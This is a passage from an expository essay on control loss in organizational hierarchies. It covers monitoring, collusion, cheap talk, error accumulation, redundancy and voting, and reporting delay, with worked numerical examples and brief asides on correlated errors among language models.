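The result depends on employees not knowing exactly when they will be checked. If they know, they work only while their superior is watching. An owner with 40 hours a week can then get at most 40 hours of work in total from her supervisors, who can get at most 40 from the workers. Extra layers add wages but no output, so the owner's time limits the firm's size. Mookherjee notes that this limit disappears once employees can't fully predict the checks. This supports Tullock's advice to inspect at random and makes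 it more important than he suggested, because a firm's size could depend on whether inspections are announced in advance.

Calvo and Wellisz also explained why a firm might pay identical people differently according to rank, a pay scale that Williamson had assumed. In the example, a supervisor with five workers brings in $500 a day before her own wage, compared with a worker's $200. The owner therefore gains by monitoring 12 supervisors instead of 5, even though each then faces only a one-in-twelve chance of a check and needs a wage of $240 to keep working. The owner's profit rises from $2,000 to $3,120, and the supervisors earn 2.4 times as much as the workers, although their job is no harder and they are no more able.

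Later economists modeled more realistic supervision. According to Mookherjee, Datta (1996) modeled firms that judge supervisors by their workers' output, and Tsumagari (1999) modeled firms that give supervisors overlapping territories so that their reports can be compared. In these models, firms could still grow without limit under plausible conditions.

### When managers' own effort counts

A manager who neglects her job usually does more damage than just letting her subordinates idle, because she also fails to plan and settle disputes. Qian (1994) modeled this in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, where the firm chooses the number of layers, the span, the wages and the effort it asks of each layer. Output is proportional to the workers' effort multiplied by the effort of every manager above them, so shortfalls in effort multiply along the chain, as losses do in Williamson's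 model.

But the firm asks for more effort near the top, where it has fewer people to pay. With a span of 10, raising the head's effort by 1 percent increases output by 1 percent. Getting the same increase from the layer three links below means paying 1,000 people to work harder. Qian found that effort and wages both fall from the top of the best hierarchy to the bottom. As the hierarchy grows, both fall for workers and rise for top managers. Goubko and Mishin add that the best span in this model is always greater than about 2.7.

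Experts disagree about whether this model limits the size of a firm. Mookherjee reads it as limiting size when nobody can work at full effort, because the losses eventually reduce revenue to nothing. Goubko and Mishin read it as showing that profit keeps rising with size. The answer depends on how close the top managers come to full effort as layers are added above the workers. If every manager loses at least 1 percent, a long enough chain loses nearly everything. But if the losses going up the chain are 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on, about 81 percent remains however long the chain becomes.

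Mookherjee's other criticism is harder to answer. Qian assumed that managers' effort multiplies output but did not model what managers do besides supervising, so the main source of control loss remains unexplained. Mookherjee concluded in 2009 that economists had not yet fully derived Williamson's α from people's incentives.

### Profits that stop on the way up

Managers' private information can also cost a firm money. McAfee and McMillan (1995) argued in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* that private information makes production inefficient even when everyone behaves rationally, and that the inefficiency grows with the distance between the person who has the information and the person who decides.

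Suppose a casting is worth $100 to an owner. Making it costs a workshop anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely, and only the workshop knows the cost. The owner does best to offer $50. The workshop accepts half the time, and she gains $25 on average. Now suppose she must buy through a manager, who keeps the difference between what she pays him and what he pays the workshop. She offers him $50, and by the same reasoning he offers the workshop $25. The workshop accepts only a quarter of the time, and her average gain falls to $12.50. A second manager would halve both the chance of acceptance and her average gain again.

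Output falls because each person in this chain gives up some production to keep a margin on the rest, not because anyone has misheard or shirked. Economists call such a margin a rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to get someone to do the job. McAfee and McMillan concluded that a firm with a long hierarchy may not survive in a competitive industry, where there is little profit to pay these rents.

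The owner can avoid the loss if the manager is willing to gamble. She could charge him $25 in advance and let him keep the full $100 for each casting. He would then offer the workshop $50, as she would have done, and break even on average. But he would lose $25 whenever the workshop refused, and a salaried manager may be unable or unwilling to take that risk. Mookherjee shows that adding a manager need not cost the owner anything if the manager can bear such losses, signs his contract before he learns his subordinates' costs, and lets the owner see either what he pays them or what he contributes himself. Mookherjee thinks these conditions fit large defence contractors better than managers inside a firm.

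### Supervisors who side with the workers

Calvo and Wellisz assumed that supervisors report their findings honestly. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, asked what happens if a supervisor and a worker can make a deal. In his example, an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces, while the owner sees only how many pieces arrive. If the owner cuts the worker's pay when the engineer reports faults, the engineer and the worker both gain by hiding the faults and sharing the money. The owner then learns nothing from the reports and has no reason to employ the engineer.

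The owner can discourage such deals by paying the engineer for evidence of faults and by making the worker's pay depend less on those faults, so that both have less to gain from a deal. But the first makes the engineer's pay depend partly on luck, so he will want extra pay to compensate, and the second gives the worker less reason to be careful. As evidence that such deals occur, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organizations mostly sided with their employees and told their superiors little about their shops. The foremen didn't need bribes, because a quiet life among the people they worked with could be enough of a reward.

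### Cheap talk

A superior often can't pay for accurate reports because she can never check them. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed such messages, which economists call cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and nobody can verify them. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* uses the standard version of their model, which is simple enough to work through.

A foundry's furnace needs repairs costing anything from $0 to $100,000, and only the foreman knows how much. The head wants to spend exactly what the furnace needs, but the foreman wants her to spend $10,000 more. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount they want, so the head does best by spending the average repair cost given what she has heard.

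The foreman can't credibly report an exact figure. If the head believed him, he would ask for $60,000 when he needed $50,000. If she subtracted $10,000, he would ask for $70,000, so Downs's counterbiases don't help here.

A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose the foreman says "low" when the furnace needs less than $30,000 and "high" otherwise. The head then spends the average need for that report, $15,000 or $65,000. If the furnace needs exactly $30,000, the foreman wants $40,000, which is equally far from both amounts. If it needs less, he prefers $15,000, and if it needs more, he prefers $65,000, so he has no reason to lie. Because he wants $10,000 more than the furnace needs, no report with three or more categories would be honest. If he wanted at least $25,000 more, even a two-category report would not be honest, and the head would spend $50,000 whatever the foreman said.

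Without any report, the head's typical error (the square root of her average squared error) is about $28,900. The foreman's two-word report reduces it to $17,600. But if she let him choose the amount, the error would be only $10,000 each time. Liang cites Wouter Dessein's general result from 2002 that, in direct dealings, handing over the decision is better than asking for a report whenever the report would convey any information. This is a stronger argument for local decisions than the one Tullock gave, because it holds even over a single link between two people who understand each other perfectly.

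Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, found, however, that if gathering information takes effort, the foreman passes on everything he has learned. This is presumably because he would not make the effort to learn details that he could not credibly report. The head could still be badly informed, even though a search of the foreman's files would show that nothing had been withheld.

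### A biased manager in the middle

Suppose the foreman now reports to a manager, who reports to the head. The manager also has a bias, and he hears only "low" or "high". If he wants to overspend by $20,000, he wants the head to spend $35,000 when he hears "low". She will spend $15,000 if he passes the report on and $65,000 if he changes it. Since $15,000 is closer to what he wants, he passes the report on unchanged, although his bias is twice the foreman's. Any manager whose bias is smaller than $25,000 in either direction does the same, and so would ten such managers in a row. A manager who wants to overspend by more than $25,000 would always say "high", so the head would ignore him and learn nothing.

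Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, proved in general that when nobody in the chain randomizes, intermediaries can't improve the information, their order doesn't matter, and making any of them more biased never helps. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* studies a different game, in which a sender has to win over everyone in a chain, but the logic is similar. It describes one natural strategy as "persuading the least persuadable individual in the hierarchy".

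In these chains, a report gets through whole unless someone is biased enough to block it, so losses don't multiply from link to link. Long chains are still riskier because they are more likely to include such a person. If each of five managers between a foreman and the head has a 5 percent chance of being that biased, the report gets through 77 percent of the time. A researcher who averaged over many firms would see what looks like a steady loss at each link, even though no report had lost only part of its content.

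A biased manager can even help, if he sometimes misreports. Liang attributes this result to Maxim Ivanov and to Ambrus and colleagues. Suppose the foreman wants to overspend by $30,000, so the head would learn nothing from him directly. She puts between them a thrifty manager who wants to spend $10,000 less than necessary. The foreman says "low" if he needs less than $20,000 and "high" otherwise. The manager always passes on "low", but he changes "high" to "low" three-eighths of the time.

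When the head hears "low", the true need averages $40,000, because many of these reports began as "high". When she hears "high", it averages $60,000. The foreman is now willing to admit that he needs little, because the admission gets him $40,000. Without the manager's interference, it would get him $10,000, and he would never make it. After hearing "high", the manager wants $50,000, which is equally far from $40,000 and $60,000, so he has no reason to prefer sending one message over the other.

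The gain is small, since the head's typical error falls only from $28,900 to about $27,100. It is also fragile, because a manager who doesn't care which message he sends has no particular reason to change exactly three in eight. The example shows that a distorting layer need not make things worse, but it would be a poor guide to hiring managers. The best kind of manager also depends on whether the head asks for reports or delegates the decision. Liang finds that if she delegates, she does best with a manager whose bias lies between her own and the foreman's.

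### Should the head go around the manager?

Downs thought that a superior should sometimes bypass the intermediate layers, but many firms discourage employees from talking to anyone above their immediate boss. Friebel and Raith (2001) offer an explanation in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*. A manager who hires and trains an able subordinate may be replaced by her. If she can tell the head of the firm that she is better than he is, he may prefer to hire someone worse.

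He can't do this freely, because a weak subordinate makes his results worse. Suppose an unproductive manager's project succeeds 60 percent of the time with a strong subordinate and 40 percent with a weak one. He keeps his job if it succeeds, unless the head has learned that his subordinate is better. If the strong subordinate's message gets through to the head half the time, the manager's chance of keeping his job is 30 percent with her and 40 percent with the weak one, so he hires the weak one. He prefers the strong one only if her message gets through less than a third of the time. Depending on the numbers, the head may do best with an open channel, a partly open one or none.

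Friebel and Raith expect firms to enforce the chain of command more strictly where top managers find it hard to monitor hiring, where good subordinates are costly to find, and where much of an employee's reward comes late in a career. They point out that universities reduce the threat of being replaced by guaranteeing professors' jobs. Their evidence is suggestive at best. They quote management writers who warn that bypassed managers become resentful, and cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9 percent had subordinates appraise their superiors. But firms could avoid such appraisals for other reasons, such as staff fearing retaliation.

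In *Value of Middle Managers*, Honryo and Miura (2023) consider a head who decides when to investigate. An employee proposes a project and writes a technical report on it. A manager reads the report and recommends for or against the project. The head can follow his advice or spend time reading the report herself. The manager dislikes it when she reads the report, perhaps because it makes more work for him or hurts his pride.

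Honryo and Miura found that always reading the report is never the best policy, even if reading it takes little effort and the manager is very biased. The head does better by trusting some recommendations and checking others. For instance, she may be able to reject a project unread if a manager who loves new projects advises against it. The possibility of an investigation also makes his advice more reliable. When his bias is large, his advice and her investigations are worth more together than separately, whereas a manager with a small bias makes investigating less necessary. They also found that a slightly biased manager is more useful if he is biased against change, because employees have to make a better case to convince him.

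They mention Google, which tried to do without engineering managers in the early 2000s. The experiment failed within months, partly because many employees took questions about expense reports and personal conflicts directly to co-founder Larry Page. Those employees used up his time but were not trying to mislead him, so the case illustrates how much time investigating can take rather than the value of a biased adviser.

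### What remains of Downs's claims

The cheap-talk models confirm Downs's central claim that officials with their own aims will not tell their superiors all they know. They also strengthen it, because information is lost even when the superior knows exactly how the official is biased. Tirole's engineer supports Downs's warning that inspectors may need inspecting, although in Calvo and Wellisz's model a firm can afford to inspect its inspectors at every level.

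The Law of Diminishing Control does not hold in general. If superiors can check without warning and do so honestly, a large firm can control its workers as well as a small one. Distortions also need not accumulate as reports rise, since a chain of moderately biased managers can pass on a coarse report without degrading it further. Bypassing managers can lead them to hire worse people, so the head may gain more from being able to bypass them than from doing it routinely.

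His claim that the top receives too rosy a picture depends on what the head knows. In the furnace example, she hears only "low" or "high", but on average she spends exactly the right amount. If she thinks the foreman wants $10,000 too much when he wants $20,000 too much, he will say "high" whenever he needs more than $20,000, and she will overspend by $5,000 on average. Self-interest alone therefore makes reports vague, but they mislead the head systematically only if she misjudges the people who send them, which is easier to do in a large organization.

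## Noise and redundancy: do errors add up, multiply or cancel?

People mishear and misremember reports even when they have nothing to hide. Williamson multiplied these losses along the chain of command. In 1980, Marris and Mueller instead proposed a model in which cumulative errors grow only linearly with the length of the chain, and an organization with effective monitoring could grow forever without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe this model and reject it.

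### Adding, multiplying and damping

If each link damages a share e of what is still sound, the share damaged after n links is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For small losses this is almost the same as n × e. Over six links:

| Loss per link | Total if losses add | Total if losses multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 30% | 26.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 46.9% |

The gap between multiplying and adding losses is wide only when each link loses a lot. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates that AI agents keep 57 percent of single findings when they write up their results. Two such steps would lose 67 percent if losses multiply and 86 percent if they add.

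Adding errors gives the larger total because it counts damage to content that is already lost. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn are right that a link can damage only what is still intact, but this makes large firms look slightly better than linear growth in errors would.

Marris and Mueller's optimism about large firms therefore depends on monitoring. In their equation, the message received at one level equals b times the message sent from the level above, plus a random error. They thought effective monitoring could bring b below 1. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that a copy would then be more faithful than its original, but a b below 1 only means that each link shrinks whatever it passes on, including earlier errors.

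Suppose a foundry produces 100 tonnes more scrap than normal, and each link adds a random error of typically 5 tonnes. If b is 1, the accumulated error is typically 16 tonnes after ten links and 22 after twenty. It grows with the square root of the chain's length because some errors cancel. If b is 0.9, the typical accumulated noise never exceeds about 11.5 tonnes, but only 35 of the original 100 tonnes are left in the report after ten links. After twenty, only 12 are left, and the head can hardly tell the excess scrap from the noise. Damping keeps the total error bounded, but the bound is about 100 tonnes, which is how wrong the head would be with no report.

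### What a relay can't restore

A manager can't recover the lost information by studying the report more carefully. Let X be the facts at the foundry, Y the report he receives and Z the report he sends on. If Y is his only source about the foundry, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, compares information to a physical quantity that can be destroyed but not created. Researchers use the inequality mainly to prove that something is impossible, according to Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*.

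The inequality does not apply to a foreman who questions a garbled order, because his own knowledge of the foundry is a second source. The same is true of a manager who compares a report with last year's figures or telephones the workshop. Marris and Mueller have a point if monitoring means this kind of check, but if it means rereading the same message, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn are right that it cannot help, however often it is done.

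### A yes-or-no report

Suppose a foreman reports whether a furnace is safe, and each link turns a yes into a no, or a no into a yes, with probability ε = 0.05. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out the same problem for a memory unit that has to keep repeating its own contents. If the report is wrong with probability p before a link, then after it the probability is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Starting from a correct report, n links give

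pₙ = ½ [1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ]

After ten links, the report is wrong 33 percent of the time. Adding the ten error rates would have given 50 percent. The chance that at least one link makes a mistake is 40 percent, but a second mistake sometimes reverses the first. So a message garbled along the way can still arrive correct, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn thought would be odd. This doesn't help the head much, because he can't tell which reports have ended up correct.

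The report's advantage over a coin toss shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, at every link. An error rate of 5 percent therefore has the same effect as a fidelity of 0.90. Sun shows that such a link passes on at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information that reaches it, or 81 percent here. If the original answer was equally likely to be yes or no, it carried one bit. After ten links the report can carry at most 0.12 bits, and it carries about 0.09.

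### Three reports instead of one

Downs had recommended redundant channels, and von Neumann calculated how much they can achieve. Suppose every manager hears about the same furnace from three subordinates whose information came through separate chains. He believes whatever at least two of them say and passes it on, again with a 5 percent chance of a mistake. If each report is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The manager's own report is then wrong with probability

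p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

| Links | Wrong in a single chain | Wrong with a vote of three at each manager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 32.6% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 43.9% | 5.9% |

The error stays near 6 percent however many layers there are. Most of it comes from the last link, and votes lower down can't correct it. A head who compared three such reports himself and went with the majority would be wrong only 1 percent of the time.

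The method works only if the links aren't too noisy. The error settles where p′ = p. One solution is always ½, because a vote among three coin tosses is another coin toss. Dividing that solution out leaves

(1 − 2ε)p² − (1 − 2ε)p + ε = 0

and the smaller root is

p = ½ [1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))]

A solution below ½ exists only if ε is less than 1/6. When reports are barely better than a coin toss, a vote of three multiplies their advantage by 1.5, and the next link multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, which gives the limit of 1/6. With link noise of 8 percent, the error settles at about 11 percent, and with 15 percent noise it settles at 31 percent. With 17 percent noise, reports that have passed through a long chain are no better than a coin toss.

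This limit applies to relaying a single fact. Managers also combine different facts, and von Neumann's proof that a machine doing the equivalent would stay reliable required each part to fail less than 0.73 percent of the time. He said this figure had no absolute significance and that more copying could raise it.

According to *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018), Hajek and Weller later proved that no other way of combining three reports can exceed voting's noise limit of 1/6, provided that each output goes to only one recipient. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for any odd number of reports, which is about 23 percent for five and 30 percent for nine.

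Size is a more serious obstacle. Von Neumann called his construction impractical because each further layer roughly triples its size. In the example, ten links would require 19,683 foremen to watch one furnace. Makur and colleagues found an arrangement that needs far fewer people, in which subordinates report to several managers. If each person takes the majority report of three people chosen at random from the layer before, the layers have to widen only with the logarithm of the chain's length, and the limit on noise is still 1/6. Briend, Devroye and Lugosi (2023), in *Broadcasting in random recursive dags*, also found a noise limit in growing networks, where each newcomer takes the majority report of several earlier members.

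Even then, a superior who has time for nine reports and hears about each matter three times learns of three matters instead of nine. In a strict hierarchy, the subordinates would also break the rule that each answers to one superior.

In a strict hierarchy, each person hears an order from only one superior, so no one can correct errors by comparing several versions and taking the majority. A worker at the bottom of a long chain can guess the original order only slightly better than chance. The workers' versions taken together may still reveal it. In results that Makur and colleagues review, someone who could question the entire bottom layer would do better than chance at any depth if s(1 − 2ε)² is greater than 1, where s is the span and ε is the error rate at each step. With a span of 10, this holds for error rates up to 34 percent, but pooling the versions is of little use to workers who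 each have to act alone.

### When the reporters share a mistake

The benefit of voting depends on subordinates making mistakes independently. If all three always make the same mistake, the majority report is the same as any single report. The formula becomes p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, the same as for a single chain. The report is still wrong 33 percent of the time after ten links, but there are three times as many reports to read at every step.

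Partial dependence does less damage. Suppose that some of the time the three reports are copies of one another, and otherwise their mistakes are independent. With link noise of 5 percent, the long-run error is:

| How often the three reports are copies | Error settles at |
|---|---|
| Never | 5.9% |
| 25% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 12.7% |
| 75% | 33.3% |
| 78% or more | 50% |

Voting can also increase error, because it strengthens whichever answer is already more likely. Suppose a misleading gauge gives each foreman a 60 percent chance of calling a dangerous furnace safe. A long single chain would bring the chance of error down toward 50 percent, but repeated voting raises it to 94 percent.

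Adding more reporters helps only up to a point. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* gives the relevant formula for votes among AI agents. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the share who are right is

p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

which never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out. By this measure, N correlated reporters are worth N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, ten reporters are worth 3.6, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five.

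AI models can supply extra reports cheaply, but they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. Buying models from several suppliers may therefore add little independence.

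In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since weak models had the same vote as strong ones and a user may not know beforehand which model is best. But if their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 70 percent of the time would produce a correct majority about 95 percent of the time. Shared training could explain the shared errors, but so could questions with one tempting wrong answer, which could mislead people in the same way.

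Von Neumann partly remedied copied mistakes by shuffling the lines in his machine before each vote, so that lines split from one source would not feed the same vote. A firm can likewise avoid asking three managers who all rely on the same foreman, but this doesn't help if every foreman has the same faulty gauge.

### A second chain or a shorter one

Few firms could afford three sources for everything. In 1984, *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used Williamson's approach to simulate cheaper remedies in organizations with 3 to 11 levels. It compared dual hierarchies (two chains of command), mentoring, and stronger ties between superiors and their direct subordinates. It recommended dual hierarchies for small organizations and those with high staff turnover, and mentoring for large ones and those with low turnover. Stronger ties suited both groups.

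Arithmetic suggests why size might matter. Suppose each link passes on a message with probability 0.90. Three levels have two links, so the message gets through one chain 81 percent of the time and at least one of two independent chains 96 percent of the time. If a mentor instead lets it skip the middle level, it gets through 90 percent of the time. With eleven levels, the figures are 35 percent for one chain, 58 for two, and 59 if mentors let it skip every second level. A second long chain is as likely to fail as the first, whereas skipping levels removes links. Turnover presumably matters because a mentor and a junior colleague need years to get to know each other.

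In the simulation, control also had to be high throughout the organization when one unit's work depended on another's. A foundry that follows its orders perfectly still can't deliver good castings if the pattern shop sends it the wrong molds.

Two sources, unlike three, can disagree without producing a majority, so someone has to decide whether one yes is enough. Sah and Stiglitz compared requiring both approvals with requiring only one in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). If each of two reviewers approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, requiring both to approve lets through 64 percent of the good and 9 percent of the bad. Requiring only one lets through 96 percent of the good and 51 percent of the bad. The better rule depends on whether the firm loses more from rejecting a good project or from approving a bad one.

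Colleagues of the same rank can also check one another without adding a second chain. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* analyzes these sideways ties, named after the management theorist Henri Fayol, and finds that they can limit the control loss in Williamson's model. They help more when superiors have a wide span of control, but only if superiors keep their influence while their subordinates influence one another. Foremen who compare notes may correct a misheard order, but they may also come to share a mistake and all report it to their superior, which would make a vote among them less reliable.

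### Poor questions and sudden collapse

Information can also deteriorate over time across a single link, as it does between the boss and the honest worker in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's simulation. The sudden collapses in the simulation depended on raising the quality of the boss's questions to the power of 1.2 and on how much information the worker volunteered.

The printed program shows what the exponent does. Leaving out the noise, if the boss has a share x of the information she needs, then after one exchange, which takes two periods, she has

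x¹·² + 0.003

up to a maximum of 1. The 0.003 is what the worker volunteers. If she is 1 percent short, this is enough for her to recover. If she is 5 percent short, she has 79 percent of what she needs after ten exchanges and 27 percent after twenty. The tipping point is a shortfall of about 1.5 percent. Noise can push her past it quickly, because a single message can lose up to 2 percent. With an exponent of 1, there is no tipping point, and a boss who was 5 percent short would recover fully in 17 exchanges.

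A collapse doesn't require an exponent of exactly 1.2. At 1.1 the tipping point is a shortfall of about 3 percent, and at 1.05 it is about 6 percent, so a collapse would take more bad luck and more time. Below about 1.008 there is no tipping point. The result depends on whether poor questions damage answers more than proportionally.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn apply the exponent to the boss's question in their program, but to the noise in their numbered description of the model. Applying it to the noise would make each error slightly larger without creating a vicious circle. The program also averages every plotted line over 100 trials, which would smooth out collapses that happen at random times. It is therefore probably not the exact program used for the published runs.

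Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn wrote that they could add other sources of information "without affecting the pattern of results". But in their equation, a large enough second source prevents the collapse. If the worker volunteered about 7 percent of what the boss needs at each exchange, instead of 0.3 percent, the boss would recover from any shortfall without further noise, even with an exponent of 1.2. They mention that Unilever's Dutch branch cultivated its works councils, which represent employees, partly because they gave managers another source of information. A council like that might well supply 7 percent of what a boss needs.

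## Report volume and delay: hierarchies as information processors, 1979 to 2026

A works council gives a boss another source of information, but also more to read. From 1979, economists built models in which the main obstacle is the time it takes to read reports. Nobody in these models misleads anyone, and in most of them nobody makes mistakes, but the firm has to get through many reports before they go out of date.

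### Wages against delay

Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, considered a hierarchy that oversees a fixed number of productive units at the lowest total cost, counting both wages and the losses from slow decisions. Suppose that 64 workshops each send in a report, and that a manager needs an hour for every report or summary he receives:

| Spans, from the top down | Managers | Hours until the head has finished |
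|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 16, 4 | 17 | 20 |
| 4, 16 | 5 | 20 |
| 8, 8 | 9 | 16 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 21 | 12 |

Spans of 4 and 16 take 20 hours in either order, but putting the wide span at the bottom requires 5 managers instead of 17. Keren and Levhari found that spans should generally widen from the top down. If wages don't matter, equal spans are best, since two spans of 8 take only 16 hours. This agrees with some evidence that spans widen toward the bottom in businesses but are more uniform in armies, where cost is secondary. The Fortune 500 companies described earlier fit only in part, because their spans are widest at the bottom but narrowest in the middle.

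Three spans of 4 are faster still, so a firm that needs quick decisions should add layers. General Electric did the opposite in 2002, when its chief executive had the heads of four finance businesses report directly to him to speed up decisions. *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2009) offers an explanation. In its model, managers also spend time coordinating their subordinates to avoid duplicated work. If people work much faster when they specialize, urgency can favor wide spans and few layers, presumably because a wide span divides the work finely without another round of coordination.

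### Adding up four reports

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as processors of limited capacity and asks how quickly a given number of them can turn reports into a decision. Van Zandt and Radner (1996), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, give a simple example of a firm that bases its output on the total demand reported by four sales offices. In one period, a manager can read one number and add it to a running total.

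A single manager needs four periods to add up four offices' figures. Two managers can each add up two offices' figures in two periods, and in the third period one of them adds the other's subtotal to his own. They finish a period sooner but do five readings instead of four, because one of them also has to read the other's subtotal.

The work can't be finished in two periods, however many managers share it. After one period, no manager's total covers more than one office's report. In each later period, a manager can add one colleague's total to his own, so the largest number of reports covered by any one total can at most double. Adding up N reports therefore takes at least 1 + log₂ N periods, rounded up.

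Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the time that P managers need in Radner's fastest hierarchy as

N/P + log₂ P

when the numbers divide evenly. For 1,024 reports:

| Managers | Periods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 258 |
| 32 | 37 |
| 128 | 15 |
| 512 | 11 |

With 512 managers the firm reaches the minimum delay of 11 periods, and hiring more would not reduce it. If the number of reports and the number of managers both double, the delay rises by one period. Delay therefore grows much more slowly than the organization, as does the length of the chain of command.

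In Radner's fastest hierarchy, every manager, including the head, starts by reading original reports. Half of the managers then hand their totals to the other half, half of the recipients hand on their combined totals, and so on, so the head hears directly from people at every level. An ordinary pyramid of 31 managers, in which each superior has two subordinates, would need 72 periods instead of 37, because the upper managers have nothing to do while the lowest ones read.

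Schulte and Grüner also asked what happens when managers make mistakes. Their managers look for the best project by comparing two at a time. If they pick the worse one 10 percent of the time, a single manager who works through 64 projects, keeping the one he prefers each time, ends up with the best project only 14 percent of the time, because a project he sees early has to win up to 63 comparisons. With 32 managers in Radner's hierarchy, the best project has to win only six comparisons, and it is chosen 53 percent of the time.

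More layers improve this decision, whereas in Tullock's whispering game they could only make the message worse. The managers at every link here do work that someone else would otherwise have to do, while a manager who only relays a message adds errors without saving anyone work. The example is somewhat artificial because it assumes that a manager is as likely to confuse an excellent project with a terrible one as with a good one.

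### A steady stream of reports

Radner's fastest hierarchy suits a single batch of reports, but most firms receive new ones all the time. Dewatripont and Bolton (1995) therefore distinguish a concern for delay from a concern for throughput, the number of reports an organization can handle in a given time. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, compare three ways of handling batches of four reports:

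| Arrangement | Delay | Total readings | Can start a new batch every |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager reads all four | 4 periods | 4 | 4 periods |
| Two managers read two each, and one adds the other's total | 3 periods | 5 | 3 periods |
| Two managers read two each, and a third adds their totals | 4 periods | 6 | 2 periods |

The three-manager arrangement is an ordinary hierarchy. It takes as long as one manager working alone but handles twice as many batches. If a new batch arrived every two periods, two managers would fall further behind with each batch.

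*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) added another reason to divide the reading. People absorb information faster when they specialize in one kind. Suppose a foundry produces 20 reports a day on castings and 20 on wages. A generalist who takes ten minutes over each needs 400 minutes. Two specialists who take six minutes over each need 240 minutes between them, plus ten for one to read the other's summary. Hiring the second person saves 150 minutes of work, so it makes sense even if nobody is in a hurry. Without the gain from specialization, it would add ten minutes of work.

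Bolton and Dewatripont found that efficient networks are centralized and that people delegate to subordinates only when they are overloaded. Delegation always adds some reading time, so a manager who can handle the work alone should do so.

### When a summary is too old to be worth reading

Reports are older by the time a manager receives a summary of them, and the manager can't read newer information while listening to a subordinate. Van Zandt and Radner compare this to choosing between today's newspaper and a subordinate's summary of the previous five days' news.

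Their model shows when he should choose the newspaper. Demand at each sales office changes independently, and a report loses a fixed proportion of its value as a forecast in each period. Suppose it loses half. A report that is one period old is worth ½. A subordinate's summary can combine reports that are two, three, four or more periods old, which together are worth at most

¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½

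The summary is therefore worth no more than one fresh report. If reports lose value at this rate or faster, one manager should make each forecast alone, however large the firm and even if assistants cost nothing. If reports lose value more slowly, the number of people who should contribute to each forecast grows without limit as the firm grows.

Delay limits the size of a firm in this model only under some conditions. When the offices' demands are independent, a large firm can't do as well as several small ones by running copies of them as divisions, because someone has to combine the divisions' forecasts, which get older in the meantime. When the firm only has to estimate a trend that affects every office alike, it can use one small firm's forecasting method and apply the result everywhere. The economist Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1934 that coordination can't expand with the firm because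 every decision has to pass through a single brain. Van Zandt and Radner instead attribute the difficulty to the time it takes to combine information, which extra staff can reduce but not eliminate.

### Problems that never need to reach the top

In 2000, Luis Garicano proposed a hierarchy that passes up questions instead of summaries. Workers solve routine problems themselves and refer exceptional ones to experts, which saves the firm the cost of teaching every worker to solve problems they rarely meet. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) builds on this model.

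Suppose a foundry's workers meet 1,000 problems a day and solve 900. Their supervisors solve 90 of the remaining 100 and pass 10 to the head. She misses nothing she needs, because the other 990 problems require no decision from her. But only 1 percent of the problems cross both links, so measuring fidelity by the share passed up would give 0.10 per link, far worse than any figure used so far.

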